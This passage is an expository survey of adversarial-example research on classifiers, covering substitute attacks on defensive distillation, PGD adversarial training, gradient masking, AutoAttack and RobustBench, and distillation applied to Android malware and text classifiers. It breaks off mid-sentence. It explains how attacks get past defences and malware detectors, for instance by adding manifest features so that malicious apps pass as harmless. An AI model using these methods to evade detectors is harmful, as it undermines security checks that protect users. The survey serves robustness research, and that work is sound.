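The team compared the signs of the two networks' gradients to understand why a substitute's gradients work against another network. If all the signs agreed, FGSM would produce the same adversarial image for both. The signs agreed far more often than chance would predict, especially in the middle of the image, where the digit is. A statistical test ruled out independence for every substitute, but its scores didn't rise with the transfer rate, and the substitute with the lowest score had the highest rate.

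### Substitute attacks on distilled networks

None of the online services offered defensive distillation, so the team trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. They attacked each network with FGSM, first using the network's own gradients and then using those of a substitute network. Distillation stopped the direct attack, but the attack through the substitute succeeded at every temperature.

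The team explains that the substitute isn't distilled, so it keeps the gradients that distillation shrinks in the target. Larger logits alone don't protect a network against an attacker who sees only labels. If distillation only multiplied the logits by 100, the distilled network would answer every query with the same label as an ordinary one. An attacker would then train the same substitute for both and produce the same adversarial examples, which would fool both equally often.

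This is why transfer counts as separate evidence. An example made on another network doesn't depend on the target's gradients, because the target only has to classify it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, and that the same method works against decision trees.

Transferred examples can expose a weakness, but their failure doesn't prove that there is none, since the substitute may be a poor match for the target. Comparing transferred and direct attacks is more useful, because when transferred examples succeed more often, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. FGSM's results on distilled networks fit this pattern at all three temperatures.

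They also suggest reasons for FGSM's unexplained failure after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$. The substitute's examples were made with a single FGSM step, so one-step changes that fool a distilled network exist. FGSM probably failed either because the distilled network's own gradient gives a poor direction or because Carlini and Wagner's version, unlike the substitute attack, had to reach a particular class.

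In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that adversarial examples transferred from an undefended substitute model also defeat defensive distillation. They tested their revised version of the defence against both direct and transferred attacks.

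## Adversarial training under stronger attacks, from 2016 to today

One-step adversarial training had a weakness similar to distillation's. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to make a single gradient step harmless while adversarial examples still exist close to the original input. Unlike distillation, adversarial training had an obvious fix, which was to train on examples from a stronger attack. The strongest defences on the main public leaderboard still work this way in 2026.

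### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training from small images to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, on batches of 32 images, 16 of which they replaced with adversarial versions. For each image, they set a random limit on how far pixels could change, up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, because networks trained with one fixed limit resisted only attacks using that limit.

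When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered by 8 levels. They call this unexpected rise in accuracy "label leaking". FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, and its change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to read the label from it. For instance, if FGSM tended to add a certain faint texture to photographs of dogs, a network could recognise the texture instead of the dog.

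The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label, and also when it took many steps, which makes its changes to the image more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. They also found that the MNIST network Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 leaked up to 79 labels among the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

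*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks that don't use the correct label. It suggests that for some small budgets the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. If so, the leaking is caused by gradients that point the wrong way, and hiding the label from the attack doesn't fix that.

The other ImageNet results fit this suspicion. Training on the recommended one-step attack raised accuracy under that attack, at 8 levels, from 27.2% to 74.5%. Against a multi-step version of the same attack, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Against a multi-step FGSM, the trained network's accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

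Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but it took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. When they tested transfer between two Inception v3 networks, with each pixel changed by up to 16 levels, more than half of the successful FGSM examples transferred, but only about 14% of those from the strongest multi-step attack did. They found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker without the network's weights would have to rely on one-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist.

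### Gradients that point the wrong way

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can do well in one-step adversarial training without becoming robust. One-step training minimises the loss on the images that a single step produces. This objective doesn't distinguish between a network that is robust to every change within the budget and one whose loss surface bends sharply close to each training image, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point while the loss stays high elsewhere.

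They tested the ImageNet network that Kurakin's team had trained. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. (The paper's wording is "within 19% of the optimum", but only reading the figure as a share fits its conclusion that the attack had become weaker.) The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

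The gradients averaged 0.17 in size in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so adversarial training had not shrunk them the way distillation does. Rescaling the logits helps an attacker against a distilled network, whose gradients are too small to follow, but it would not have helped here because the gradients pointed in a bad direction.

Two attacks that need little computation exposed the problem. One used examples made on other networks. At a budget of 16 levels, the trained network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made with its own gradients but 36.3% of those made on an undefended Inception v4. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network had shown a smaller gap of the same kind. Examples made on the trained network were also weak against other networks: Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples made on an ordinary Inception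 v3. This result favours the explanation that the trained network's gradients were misleading, because if the network had only learned to recognise FGSM examples, its gradients should still have produced good attacks on other networks.

The other attack first escapes the bent region by moving every pixel 8 levels up or down at random. It then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the remaining 8 levels for a step in that direction. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the network's gradient.

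### Training on examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training examples from other networks that they had trained beforehand and left unchanged. In each batch, the adversarial examples came either from the network in training or from one of these fixed networks, chosen at random. The network in training can't weaken the fixed networks' examples by changing its own loss surface.

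To test it, they attacked the finished networks with examples from other networks not used in training. The table gives error rates for Inception v3 at 16 levels, and the last column shows the highest error from any transferred attack.

| Training | Clean images | One step, own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
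| Ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Direct attacks on the ensemble-trained network, which use its own gradients, now do more damage than transferred attacks, as is normal for a network with useful gradients. The network looks worse than the one-step network when judged by direct attacks alone. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, switching from one-step to ensemble training lowered the highest error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

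The protection doesn't extend to white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and the random-step attack worked about as well on the ensemble-trained networks as on the earlier network. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can query the network for its probabilities could estimate its gradients and then use the random-step attack.

Their larger network came first among 70 entries in the first round of a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on photographs chosen to be easy to classify. They then published it, and most of the top final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The winner's accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against some attacks, and the highest worst-case accuracy of any entry was 53.6%.

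### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

A month after the ensemble paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took on the white-box attacker directly. They stated the goal of training as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after that change. Training therefore minimises the expected worst-case loss, which theorists also use to measure robustness. If this loss is close to zero, hardly any attack using changes in $S$ can succeed,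 whatever its method.

FGSM solves the inner problem in one step, as if the loss were linear. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Move the image to a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
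4. Bring any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, with the original label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the return to the allowed region, the projection. On CIFAR-10 they used $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ brightness levels and seven steps. A pixel that is 7 levels above its original value and should rise further would move to 9 and then back to 8. Each batch needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, where ordinary training needs one.

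The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD could easily miss the highest one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues picked five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD should therefore withstand all such attacks. Their evidence comes from ten images and does not prove the conjecture. They concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist, though such points would be hard to find with gradients.

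In step 6, Mądry and colleagues treat the altered image as fixed, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst point can also be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

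Network size also mattered. Small networks could learn the task from clean images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Keeping a whole region around each image on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the images. This result makes it more plausible that Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step training failed for lack of capacity, as they had suspected.

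On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. However, MNIST is unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding every pixel to black or white makes networks about as robust without adversarial training.

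CIFAR-10 is more informative. The next table compares the PGD-trained network with networks given ordinary and one-step training, all attacked with a budget of 8 levels. The ImageNet figures come from Kurakin and colleagues and are for attacks aimed at the least likely class. The FGSM-trained network comes from *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), whose comparison lists only clean and PGD accuracy.

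| Dataset | Training | Clean | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 78.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet | One-step examples | 77.6% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM examples | 85.2% | – | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The datasets differ too much to compare results down a column, but results within each row can be compared. After one-step training, the network looks almost as accurate under a one-step attack as on clean images, but its accuracy collapses under a multi-step attack. The PGD-trained network looks less accurate under the one-step attack but keeps most of its accuracy under the multi-step one.

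Mądry and colleagues also checked for misleading gradients. Their network kept 64.2% accuracy on PGD examples made from an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those made from an ordinary network. Direct PGD attacks were stronger, reducing accuracy to 45.8%, as expected when gradients are not misleading. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss gave a similar 46.8%. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. They called the robustness on CIFAR-10 significant but "still far from satisfactory".

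### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

PGD training was slow. The published CIFAR-10 code took nearly 83 hours when Wong and colleagues ran it on their own hardware. They went back to one-step training to see where it fails. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a budget of 8 levels and attacked with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Starting point of the FGSM step | Step size | Clean | PGD |
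|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8 levels | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point within the budget | 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point within the budget | 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point within the budget | 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In these failures, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training as soon as the drop begins preserves some of the robustness, 38.86% for the network in the first row.

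They suggest that it happens when the training examples cover too little of the allowed region. A step of 8 levels from the original image changes each pixel by exactly 8 levels (or not at all, where the gradient is zero), so the training examples never include a change of 3 or 5 levels. A 16-level step from a random point has the same result, because it moves every pixel to the limit or past it, and the projection then returns it to the limit. The random step in Tramèr and colleagues' attack doesn't help either. Their attack moves each pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then along the gradient by the other half, so each pixel ends up changed by the full budget or not at all. When they trained an MNIST network on that attack, it classified over 90% of the attack's examples correctly but only 18.0% of PGD examples.

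The explanation fits all these cases, but a random start doesn't fully remove the danger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares PGD training with N-FGSM, a later one-step method that also begins from random noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 levels, compared with 23.78% for PGD training. At 32 levels, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

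Wong and colleagues used FGSM with a random start to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes on a single graphics card. Most of the reduction from 83 hours came from two changes other than FGSM. They varied the learning rate so that training needed only 15 passes over the data, and they used lower-precision arithmetic. With the same two changes, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes.

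Their claim that the one-step method is as effective as PGD training is slightly overstated. Given 69 minutes, PGD training reached 50.69%, over four points more than the best one-step network. But one-step training does make networks robust. For small MNIST networks, they computed the exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, which gradient masking cannot distort. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

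### The 2018 audit of nine defences

By 2018, many researchers were testing new defences with multi-step attacks, and many of those defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined the nine defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the designers had chosen.

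The defences obscured their gradients in three ways, and each needed its own attack. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. The attacker can run this step as normal but compute the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

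Other defences altered the image or the network at random for every classification, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. An attacker solves this by averaging the gradient over many draws. A third type ran the image through a long loop of network evaluations before classifying it, which makes gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by searching over a different variable, chosen so that they could skip the loop.

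Six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues say that the principle behind this defence offers no protection, and that the attack fell short only because the defence works imperfectly in practice. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the designers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training.

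The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8 pixel levels, so the audit did not refute their claim. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* trains a network on multi-step examples from an earlier network and one-step examples from the current one. Its network kept 15% accuracy at half that budget, so training on examples from another network again failed to stop a white-box attacker.

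### Adaptive attacks, AutoAttack and RobustBench

None of the audit's three techniques would have worked on all seven defences, so evaluators now ask for adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) continued this work on further published defences, using code and trained models from their designers. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and because each one is different, their results are hard to compare across defences.

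AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, provides a common test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a ratio of logits that they designed to resist masking by large logits. Another, Square Attack, uses no gradients. For a network with useful gradients, the result is close to that of a careful PGD attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the difference at about one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

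RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main table uses CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The organisers exclude types of defence that only make gradient attacks ineffective, flag results that look unreliable, and invite adaptive attacks on the listed networks. Wong and colleagues' fast method still provides some robustness under this evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports their network's RobustBench accuracy under AutoAttack as 43.21%.

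AutoAttack is a minimum test and does not replace an adaptive attack, because defence designers know in advance which attacks it contains. Researchers nonetheless treat it as the standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

Some evaluations are still unsound despite better tools. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, which they call a toy problem, and that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held it back. They argue that the corresponding problems for large language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder still to evaluate. On images, Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of the same year is more favourable to adversarial training, though resilience does not mean complete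 protection.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a milder failure, the robust overfitting that Dong and colleagues linked to label noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical case in a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy jumped after epoch 100, when training first lowered the learning rate, then fell over the following epochs.

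The network keeps some of its robustness after robust overfitting but loses all of it after catastrophic overfitting. The causes also seem to differ, since catastrophic overfitting comes from training against an attack that is too weak, while robust overfitting happens with a strong one.

Stopping training at the peak avoids most of the loss. Using more images also helps, because the network doesn't see the same ones hundreds of times. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of synthetic ones from image generators.

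### What the best result cost

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, about three points above the previous best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network first on the RobustBench table. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 45.8% accuracy in 2017, under a somewhat weaker attack.

The attack used in training has hardly changed since then, but the scale of training is much larger. Bartoldson and colleagues made their training examples with ten steps of PGD, each of 2 levels, and used a loss that balances accuracy on clean and altered images. They trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides and six times as many as the previous leaders had used. Their 94-layer network should have about 365 million weights, judging by the 267 million and 316 million they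 list for 70-layer and 82-layer versions of the same design. It classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

To see what more scale would bring, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

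$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as these grow, and $E$ is what remains however large they become. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. (The symbols $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants here.)

The formula showed that earlier teams had divided their computation badly between network size and data. With a better division, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best result using 20% less training computation.

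The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching people, who also score around 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the 74% network. Because the formula extrapolates so far beyond the experiments it is based on, the exact level of the plateau is uncertain. The more modest conclusion, that relying on scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation, depends much less on the formula's details.

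Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would classify about 90% of all AutoAttack images correctly, because the attack makes the original label wrong in about 10% of them. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". The study was small, but its result agrees with that of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, who found that people also relabelled altered digits. If the estimate is right, nobody should expect a classifier to reach 100% at this budget, and the remaining gap is about 16 points instead of 26.

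The network under attack may be part of the reason. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which adversarial images fooled people more easily when they came from a robust network. The label errors in the benchmark may therefore increase as defences improve.

### Clean accuracy and untrained changes

A robust network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on them with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. Training on synthetic images has since narrowed the gap. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, includes a copy of the RobustBench table from before the 74% result, in which the leading network has 93.27% accuracy on clean images and 71.07% under AutoAttack.

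Ordinary classifiers have improved too. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with an undefended one that is 99.44% accurate. The robust networks had clean accuracies of 82% to 94%, roughly 5 to 17 points lower, and accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. Some of the loss in clean accuracy could come from older or smaller designs, so *VanillaBench* also compares each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and the loss is still substantial. Even a robust network with 94% clean accuracy makes about ten times as many errors on unattacked images as the 99.44% network, so an operator who seldom faces attacks would be accepting many more everyday errors.

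The protection also covers little beyond the changes used in training. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training budget of 0.3. Training with a larger budget helps only up to a point. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a small network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8 levels, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32, which is close to the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

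Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. For example, RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an attacker could use all of it to change one colour value of one pixel by 0.5. That is about sixteen times the change that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, so training within that L-infinity budget would never have included such a change.

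A single leaderboard score doesn't show how a network performs under other distances. *Auto-ART* tests ten networks from the RobustBench L-infinity table, with listed accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, against attacks under three distances, and reports worst-case failures that the usual test had missed. Defenders can train on several kinds of change at once, but they have to choose the kinds in advance, and an attacker can use others.

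## Later uses of distillation: a revised defence, malware and text, and robust teachers

Researchers improved adversarial training by using stronger attacks. Defensive distillation couldn't be improved this way because it didn't train on attacks, but its designers considered its independence from any particular attack its main appeal. They kept this feature when they revised the method in 2017. The form of distillation that lasted does depend on attacks, because it trains a network to copy the outputs of an adversarially trained one.

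### Uncertainty labels and an outlier class

Papernot and McDaniel changed the labels that the second network learns from. They trained the first network as usual, at temperature 1. They then left dropout, which normally runs only during training, switched on while this network labelled the training images. Each image went through the network $N = 20$ times with different units missing, which gave 20 slightly different lists of logits. The spread of these lists measures how uncertain the network is about the image:

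$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_j \left(z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\right)^2$$

Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit for class $j$ on pass $m$, and $\bar{z}_j(x)$ is its average over all passes.

The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for inputs unlike the training data. If $l$ is the correct class, $n$ the outlier class and $\sigma_{\max}$ the highest uncertainty of any training image, the new label is

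$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j = l \\ \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j = n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject it. These labels no longer show which digits resemble each other, although the 2015 paper had credited the defence's success to such relations between classes. For example, a 7 that looks like a 1 can get a high outlier value but always gets zero for class 1.

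The second network also trains at temperature 1, which removes the cause of the enlarged logits. To resist very small changes, Papernot and McDaniel added a term to its training loss:

$$-\gamma \max\left(\max_{j \neq l, n} z_j(x) - z_l(x),\; \kappa\right)$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.0005 and $\kappa$ to 40. The term resembles the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the printed formula can't be right, because it has no effect unless a wrong digit's logit exceeds the correct one's by more than 40, and then it rewards an even larger gap. The intended term was presumably $\gamma \max(\max_{j \neq l,n} z_j - z_l,\, -\kappa)$, which encourages the correct class's logit to exceed those of the other digits by up to 40.

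On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same architecture without distillation. It put fewer than 1% of clean digits in the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel then tested it against three attacks. On the undefended network, the fast gradient attack had succeeded on 90.8% of images, JSMA on 92.2%, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack on 96.0%. They counted an attack as defeated if the revised network either recovered the original digit or chose the outlier class. By this measure, it withstood a large share of the fast-gradient and JSMA images with an L2 distance below 4. The optimisation attack still had an "evasion window" when its confidence setting was between 2 and 2.5.

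The evasion window is the most important of these results, because the fast gradient attack and JSMA had also failed against the original defence. The fast gradient attack also seems to have had no target class, so it could raise the loss by pushing an image into the outlier class, which counted as a success for the defence. The other two attacks always targeted a digit.

To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data. These examples fooled the revised network about as often as direct attacks did. On the original distilled networks, transferred examples had succeeded where direct FGSM attacks failed, so the revision probably reduced the masking. It is less clear how much robustness the revision added, because the experiments used only MNIST and ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. Papernot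 and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

### An attacker who expects the outlier class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, also from later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They did not attack the revised distillation, but two of the methods they broke use its main components.

Grosse and colleagues, including Papernot and McDaniel, built a detector by adding a class to the network and training it on adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial images from an attacker who didn't know about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Their attack compares the target's logit with those of all other classes, so it avoids the extra class in the same way as any other non-target class.

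Feinman and colleagues' detector keeps dropout on during use and rejects images on which repeated runs disagree. Carlini and Wagner got past it by summing the penalties from several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units missing. This fooled the detector on 98% of images, but the average distance rose to 3.68, one of the largest increases in the study. Papernot and McDaniel use dropout only to make the labels, so an attacker on their finished network doesn't face this randomness, which was the more effective of the two components.

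These results make it doubtful that the outlier class offers much protection against an attacker who expects it. They don't settle the question, because the revision trains its outlier class on uncertain clean images instead of adversarial ones, and also uses the logit penalty. A direct test would run Carlini and Wagner's attack on the revised network, preferably on CIFAR-10, and report the average distance.

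### Android malware

Researchers also tried the original procedure outside image classification. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (June 2016), published a month before Carlini and Wagner's repaired JSMA, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested it on Android apps from DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests camera access. The average malicious app has 62 of these features.

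Their attack adapts JSMA to malicious apps. In each round, it adds the feature that most increases the probability of "harmless", up to 20 features in total. It never removes features, because that could break the app. It also adds only features from the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, where an extra line doesn't affect how the app works.

The main detector had two hidden layers of 200 units. The attack hid 63% to 69% of the malware that this detector had originally caught, depending on how much malware each training batch contained, and added 13 to 15 features on average. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case. However, the distilled detectors missed considerably more unaltered malware, and their overall accuracy was only 93% to 95%. Grosse and colleagues note that distillation protected these detectors less than it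 had protected image classifiers, where it cut JSMA's success rate to around 5%.

Even this modest gain may be partly due to gradient masking. The attack follows the derivative of the softmax probability, which tends to round to zero in a distilled network. The attack also appears to stop, and to be counted as a failure, when no available feature has a positive derivative. A vanished gradient would then look the same as a robust detector. Repeating the attack with the logits divided by the temperature would show how much of the improvement remains.

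Grosse and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They generated adversarial malware for a trained detector, then trained the detector for one more pass with 20, 100 or 250 of these samples, labelled as malicious. For the detector whose training batches contained 30% malware, 100 samples reduced the attack's success from 73% to 67%, but using more samples raised it to as much as 79%. (The 73% starting point doesn't match the 63% they report elsewhere for the same architecture and share of malware.)

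This is a weak test of adversarial training, because the detector saw a few hundred adversarial examples at most, all made before the extra training began. Goodfellow and colleagues had made new ones for every batch, and Grosse and colleagues themselves recommend repeating the process with new examples. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) is more favourable to adversarial training. It tests twelve attacks and four defences on two malware datasets, and reports that every defence except adversarial training did worse on malware than on images.

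### News articles and film reviews

Defensive distillation gave text classifiers almost no protection. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks either to sort news articles into four categories or to tell good film reviews from bad ones. They trained on 16,000 articles and 4,000 reviews.

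An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, so the attack edits whole words. It uses the gradient to rank the words by their influence on the network's output, then works down the list. It deletes adverbs, inserts words, or replaces a word with a synonym, a common typo or a word found in only one category. In one article about a film, replacing "team" with "eventing" was enough to change the predicted category from entertainment to sports.

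Soll and colleagues distilled each network at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The table gives the range over these temperatures.

| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
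| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

The attacker had to make slightly more changes, but distillation lowered the review classifier's accuracy by at least six points. The averages are higher than a typical text needed because a few texts took very many changes. The median number of changes rose from 3 to 4 for reviews and stayed at 2 for news.

Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking had little effect because their attack uses the gradient only to rank words, so its exact size doesn't matter. If some gradients vanished, the ranking would get worse and the attack would need more changes, which fits the small increase in changes. That would also explain the contrast with malware, where the attack seems to stop without a positive derivative.

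There may have been less masking because Soll and colleagues did not follow the 2015 procedure exactly. They trained the first network in the usual way and raised its temperature only to produce the soft labels. A second network that copies those labels at the same temperature ends up with logits of about the normal size. The correct labels, which made up 10% of the training loss, would still have made the logits somewhat larger.

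### Copying an adversarially trained teacher

Neither network in defensive distillation trains on adversarial examples. The first, called the teacher, is an ordinary network, so it has no robustness for the second, the student, to copy. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used an adversarially trained teacher and also trained the student on adversarial images. They wanted small networks that could run on a phone and still resist attacks.

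Write $S_T$ for the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $R_T$ for the teacher's, $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\ell$ for the usual loss on the correct label $y$. The student minimises the average of

$$\alpha T^2\, D\big(S_T(x+\delta),\, R_T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell\big(S_T(x),\, y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change within the budget $\epsilon$ that most increases the student's loss on the correct label. Each training batch goes through these steps:

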